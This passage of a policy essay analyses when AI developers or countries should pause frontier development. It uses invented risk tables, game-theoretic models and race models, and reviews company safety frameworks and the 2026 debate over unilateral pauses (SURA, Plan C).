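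Over longer periods, better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leader paused, a rival with a tenth of its computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Algorithmic progress might slow during a pause, or speed up if AI systems did more of the research.

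To use its lead well for safety work, a developer also has to know how long that lead is. If it overestimates it, a rival passes it before the safety work is finished. A developer that believes it is four to eight months ahead can safely plan on only four months.

### Four cases with the same numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. The leading developer could build a dangerous new system today, and its rival could build one in six months. The safety work takes four months for a developer that has prepared and nine for one that hasn't. Each system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if its developer skips this work and a 4% chance if its developer finishes it. Both developers eventually build their systems, and the two systems fail independently. If nobody pauses, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%.

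The table also covers a three-developer race in which two careful companies are level and a careless one is six months behind. Where it gives a range, the higher figure assumes that unfinished safety work gives no protection, and the lower one assumes that two thirds of the work gives two thirds of the protection.

| Who pauses | Month they resume | Chance of at least one catastrophe | Effect on the race |
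|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, two developers | n/a | 36% | None |
| Prepared leader alone | 4 | 23% | Leader stays two months ahead |
| Unprepared leader alone | 6 | 27–36% | Rival draws level |
| Unprepared leader alone | 9 | 23% | Rival moves three months ahead |
| Both, only the leader prepared | 6 | 13–23% | Gap stays at six months |
| Both, only the leader prepared | 9 | 8% | Gap stays at six months |
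| Nobody, three developers | n/a | 49% | None |
| Two careful companies, prepared | 4 | 26% | They stay two months ahead |
| Two careful companies, unprepared | 6 | 34–49% | Careless company draws level |

A prepared leader that pauses alone makes the world safer and keeps its lead. Most of the remaining risk comes from its rival, which has done no safety work. The leader could spend its last two months helping the rival adopt the same safeguards. If the rival's risk also fell to 4%, the total risk would fall to 8%.

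An unprepared leader has to choose between resuming with unfinished safeguards and letting its rival go ahead. If it waits until month nine, the total danger is 23%, the same as for a prepared leader, but the rival gets a three-month lead. The danger could then be higher than 23%, because the rival could use those months to build something even stronger.

The two sides in a joint pause want it to end at different times. The prepared leader is ready after four months and would have to wait five more for its rival. If the agreement instead lets each side resume when its own safety work is finished, the total danger is still 8%, but the leader builds its system in month four and the rival in month fifteen, which widens the gap between them from six months to eleven.

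If the rival alone had prepared, it would resume in month four and build its system in month ten. The leader would build its own in month nine, so its lead would shrink to one month. A rule that lets each side resume when ready therefore rewards preparation, and whichever side expects to lose ground has a reason not to agree to it.

When only the two careful companies pause, they have to agree to it first, because neither has a lead over the other. The careless company gains if they pause without having prepared safety work. If they have prepared, they stay ahead of the careless company and cut the danger nearly in half, but they can't reduce it below the 20% that comes from the careless company's system.

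These results depend on the two systems failing independently. If they would fail for the same reasons, so that the riskier system always fails when the safer one does, the total danger equals that of the riskier system. A prepared leader that paused alone would then leave the total unchanged at 20%. It could lower the danger only by making its rival's system safer, either by sharing its methods or by using its own system for defence.

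### When both sides would keep to a pause

Whether two countries would pause together depends on what each could gain by abandoning the pause. Carlsmith considers the choice from one country's point of view, with a 50% chance of extinction if it rushes and builds superintelligence first, a 60% chance if its rival does, and a 10% eventual chance if neither rushes. The country would rather lead the world itself than have its rival lead it, and it ranks a shared order between the two.

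To illustrate the choice with invented numbers, suppose the country values leading the world at 100, a shared order at 70, a world led by its rival at 40, and extinction at 0.

- If the rival is going to rush, getting there first is worth 0.5 × 100, or 50, while letting the rival win is worth 0.4 × 40, or 16. The country should rush.
- If the rival is going to hold back, rushing is still worth 50, but holding back is worth 0.9 × 70, or 63. The country should hold back too.

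Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Neither country has a reason to leave a joint pause as long as it expects the other to stay. With Carlsmith's risk figures, this holds if the shared order is worth more than about 56% as much as leading the world. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country would do better by leaving whatever the other did.

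Each country still has to trust the other enough to hold back. Suppose that if both rush, each has an even chance of winning, which makes rushing worth 33 on average. Holding back is then the better choice only if a country thinks its rival is more than about 57% likely to hold back too. Carlsmith warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because a country that expects its rival to rush will also rush, confirming the rival's fears. Inspections help by giving each country more reason to believe the other will hold back.

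He also describes an easier case, in which a country's own rush adds to the danger from its rival's rush. Holding back can then be the best choice even if the rival rushes.

Unequal preparation can make a joint pause less stable. Suppose that one country's safety work cuts the extinction risk of rushing from 50% to 20%. Rushing is now worth 80 to that country and holding back is worth 63, so it has a reason to break away even though doing so doubles the chance of extinction from 10% to 20%. A perfectly safe joint pause would still be worth only 70 to that country, so the agreement would have to offer it something more, such as a larger share of the benefits.

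Preparation is still useful, since a rush at 20% risk is much less dangerous than one at 50%. But finished safety methods make it easier for whoever has them to go ahead alone, so a country that wants a joint pause has good reason to work first on better inspections, which help both sides stop.

Differences in belief are harder to deal with. A country that believes the risk of extinction is 1% whatever anyone does would value rushing at 99 and holding back at about 69. Carlsmith points out that such a country would rush regardless of what others did, and wouldn't want an agreement under which everyone slows down. Only new evidence, or enough reward or pressure from others, would change its choice. Carlsmith thinks pressure may have a role, but he warns that cyberattacks or military strikes on AI projects could lead to war between great powers.

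A race model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman shows how the size of a team's lead limits how much safety it can choose without being overtaken. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its system causes no disaster, and gives up an equal amount of speed. The leader starts ahead by Δ. Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds a rival winning. At 0 the team doesn't mind, and at 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

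If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can overtake it by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. Overtaking gives the second team an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so Δ/*e* is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, that level is 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity raises it to 0.6.

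Preparation can have the same effect. If it halves the speed the leader gives up for each unit of safety, the leader can again reach 0.6, even with full enmity. In the model, teams can also take more risks when they know each other's capabilities, because a team that sees a close rival has more reason to cut corners. So publishing who is ahead could do harm unless the teams also have a way to agree to slow down.

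### What developers promise to do about rivals

AI companies have written similar considerations into their own rules. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under its new rules, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI acknowledged the change publicly and kept its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

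Such clauses accurately reflect the limits of stopping alone, but they let the least careful company influence what everyone else does. They also make preparation more important, because a company with a six-month lead might be willing to stop for four months of safety work but not for nine. The rules don't determine what a company will do, however. Anthropic delayed its next model in November although its policy no longer included a firm commitment to stop.

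Competition law gives companies another reason to be cautious about agreeing to slow down together. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, Scott Alexander proposes that their employees make such agreements instead, because negotiations between unions attract less antitrust scrutiny. In his example, OpenAI orders its researchers to adopt a design that is harder to monitor, arguing that Anthropic will otherwise build it first. The researchers could ask Anthropic's researchers whether they would strike if Anthropic tried to build it.

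He thinks companies would have to listen, because top researchers are hard to replace. That gives employees at careful companies some power, but it doesn't restrain a rival whose staff don't share their concerns.

### Helping the less prepared

Publishing safety methods is the simplest way to help a less prepared rival. If the rival won't pause anyway, a method that works can only make its system less dangerous, unless the method also makes the system more capable, as some do. If publishing saved the rival two months in the earlier example, the rival would catch up just as the prepared leader finished its safety work, while an unprepared leader would have only four months to do nine months of work.

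In a joint pause, shared methods might let the less careful side resume too soon. Suppose that the leader's method lets its unprepared rival finish in five months instead of nine. If the method works as well for the rival, the total risk is still 8% and everyone saves four months. If the rival applies it badly and its system keeps a 12% risk, the total risk is about 16%. The rival could still go ahead with that system if the rule for resuming only required developers to show that they had adopted an approved method. Requiring them to show that the system itself is safe would prevent this, if the tests are good enough.

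Sharing can also give away commercial or military secrets. Carlsmith expects this risk to be manageable for safety research, partly because developers wouldn't have to share all of it if each had to make its own safety case. The AI Futures Project recommends making all AI research public under an international agreement, but thinks it less desirable for the United States to do so alone. The case for acting alone depends largely on whether Chinese companies would steal the secrets anyway.

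Requiring companies to devote the same share of their computing power to safety research wouldn't prepare them equally. At 25%, a company with 400,000 chips would devote 100,000 to safety, while one with 40,000 would devote only 10,000. The smaller company would benefit from the larger one's published research, but it would have less capacity to adapt those methods to its own systems. A US rule also wouldn't bind a Chinese company. But the AI Futures Project notes that such a rule treats all frontier companies alike, so a government couldn't easily use it to punish a company it disliked.

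Outside evaluators could show which companies are ready to resume. The group suggests that once all companies trusted the same risk assessments, they might reduce the risk step by step, each responding to what the others had done. It calls this arrangement very fragile, because if one company broke away, all of them could start racing again.

Within one country, a regulator can examine each company's secrets without passing them to competitors. But Carlsmith expects an international review of safety cases to leak secrets between rival countries. Those leaks would in effect eliminate the leading country's lead in algorithms. Any secret project could also use them to catch up sooner, which would shorten the pause.

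Evaluators also need companies to give them access. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has agreed to at least some form of embedded evaluators. A law could require less willing companies to do the same, but legislation might also make access harder to get. Rob Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, criticizes a draft federal bill that he says Anthropic had been circulating. The bill would prevent US states from requiring companies to get independent evaluations.

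Under the same draft, the federal government could halt a model's training only by going to a single court and proving an imminent risk that no milder measure would remove. The order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its whole case again to renew it. Even the prepared developer in the example above needs much more time than that. Wiblin doubts that a credible 10% chance of human extinction within the next year would clearly be enough for an order.

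Richer or better prepared developers could also provide others with trained staff, computing power or money. Carlsmith describes an earlier proposal by Amodei in which a coalition of democracies would use rewards and penalties to get other countries to accept rules for AI. Such aid could give a laggard a reason to join a pause in which it would otherwise lose ground. But trained staff and chips are also useful for capabilities research, a risk the donor could limit by lending computing power only for safety tests that inspectors can watch. A laggard that expects help also has less reason to prepare on its own.

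### Whether a careful company should stop alone

Debates about pausing often turn into debates about one party stopping alone. In 2023, a commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* complained that the essay treated a pause as something only some countries would do, not as a stopgap until international regulation. Another commenter couldn't see the difference. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 427* that the debate had mostly failed to get past the false claim that a pause has to be unilateral.

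In *Against SURA* (2026), he addressed people who do want companies to stop alone, a position he calls SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Zvi Mowshowitz, who disagrees with him, quotes his definition. Under it, companies that take the danger of misaligned AI seriously must stop even if they expect others to keep racing. Employees who take it seriously, including those who work on safety, should resign, and countries that do should unilaterally ban or heavily restrict AI progress.

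Alexander's first choice, which he calls Plan A, is a global pause. He thinks it probably won't happen, so he also wants to preserve Plan C, in which the careful companies build up a lead and then use it for safety work. As Vitalik Buterin describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), the careful companies widen their lead, agree among themselves to pause when AI is about to become seriously dangerous, and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it just before the careless companies catch up.

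According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander believes that much of humanity's chance of survival lies in this fallback. If the people most worried about safety resign and their companies stop, nobody careful will have a lead to use for safety. Alexander therefore favors campaigning for a global pause while preparing to carry out Plan C as well as possible.

Mowshowitz agrees that a global pause is best. He also agrees that people should take the fallback seriously, and considers this Alexander's strongest point. He accepts that Plan C would suffer if everyone followed SURA completely, but he doesn't think this means any particular person should stay. A few resignations might help both plans by drawing attention to the danger, and the world can prepare for Plan C without every careful person working on it.

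He also objects that helping to build something that might kill everyone is wrong in itself, although he accepts that people sometimes have to weigh such a wrong against its consequences. He rejects the argument that building the system is fine because someone else would build it anyway.

The two also disagree about how likely Plan C is to work. Alexander puts the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%, and believes a really good version of the plan would succeed at least 90% of the time. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, told him it was "extremely wild" to expect companies to solve alignment alone with a lead of six to twelve months. Mowshowitz is less certain than Habryka but thinks the chance of failure could be above 90%. The methods might not work, the labs might carry them out badly, or people might have no good plan for what to do with an aligned superintelligence.

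Plan C therefore relies heavily on preparation. If the companies need nine months of safety work and have a six-month lead, the plan fails even if they pause exactly as promised. Supporters of the plan should want the companies to show now, on current models, how quickly they can turn research into working safeguards.

Alexander's case also relies on the careful company's system doing some good beyond being safe itself. In the invented example with two developers, the risk is 20% if the leader stops for good, because only the rival's system is built, and 23% in total if a prepared leader pauses and then builds its own system too. Building is the better choice only if the leader's safe system or methods would cut the rival's risk from 20% to below about 17%. Alexander's case is therefore much stronger if a safe system would help defend the world than if it would only add another danger.

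Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has a different objection. He thinks Plan C amounts to the openly nationalistic case for racing, because in both, people who believe they are the good side accelerate to stay ahead of the bad side. He believes people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Plan C does badly by this standard, since any company that considers itself careful could use the same reasoning to speed up. The result would be the crowded race that Carlsmith expects to leave everyone with a short lead.

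Ben Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander's reply that he had repeatedly put a mutual pause first and a pause among the careful companies second. Alexander accepted that the careful companies might fail to reach an agreement. This concession is serious because two careful companies that are level with each other have no lead to use for a pause unless they stop together.

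A unilateral pause can be a middle course between stopping for good and racing to build up a lead. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea. In Irving's version, one frontier company stops its capabilities research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if others don't follow.

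Alexander might prefer that companies promise to pause only if others do. Irving doubts that such a promise would be easier to get than a pause, because a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, which companies rarely do. A company that pauses unilaterally can define the pause to suit its own teams and work with others on a common definition later.

A prepared company would lose much less by trying Irving's plan. If the leader in the invented example were prepared and stopped for two months to see whether its rival would follow, it could do half of its safety work in that time. If the rival carried on, the leader could finish the rest and still be two months ahead. An unprepared leader would do less than a quarter of the work in the same two months and could not finish it within its lead. It could still resume with a four-month lead, so it would lose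 two months but stay ahead.

Public attention to AI jumped after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone. Mowshowitz reports in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that the pollster David Shor found the importance voters gave to AI rose as much in one week as in the previous year. Soares, who used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, went to meet one member of Congress and ended up answering questions from about six.

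Mowshowitz takes this as clear evidence that resigning works. But attention was already rising after the attack on Hugging Face, so the resignation can't account for all of the increase. AI also still ranked only 22nd of the 39 issues in Shor's list. Lawmakers' interest makes a global pause more likely, but it doesn't make anyone better prepared for one. The researchers who resign could help with that preparation by continuing their safety work elsewhere and publishing the results.
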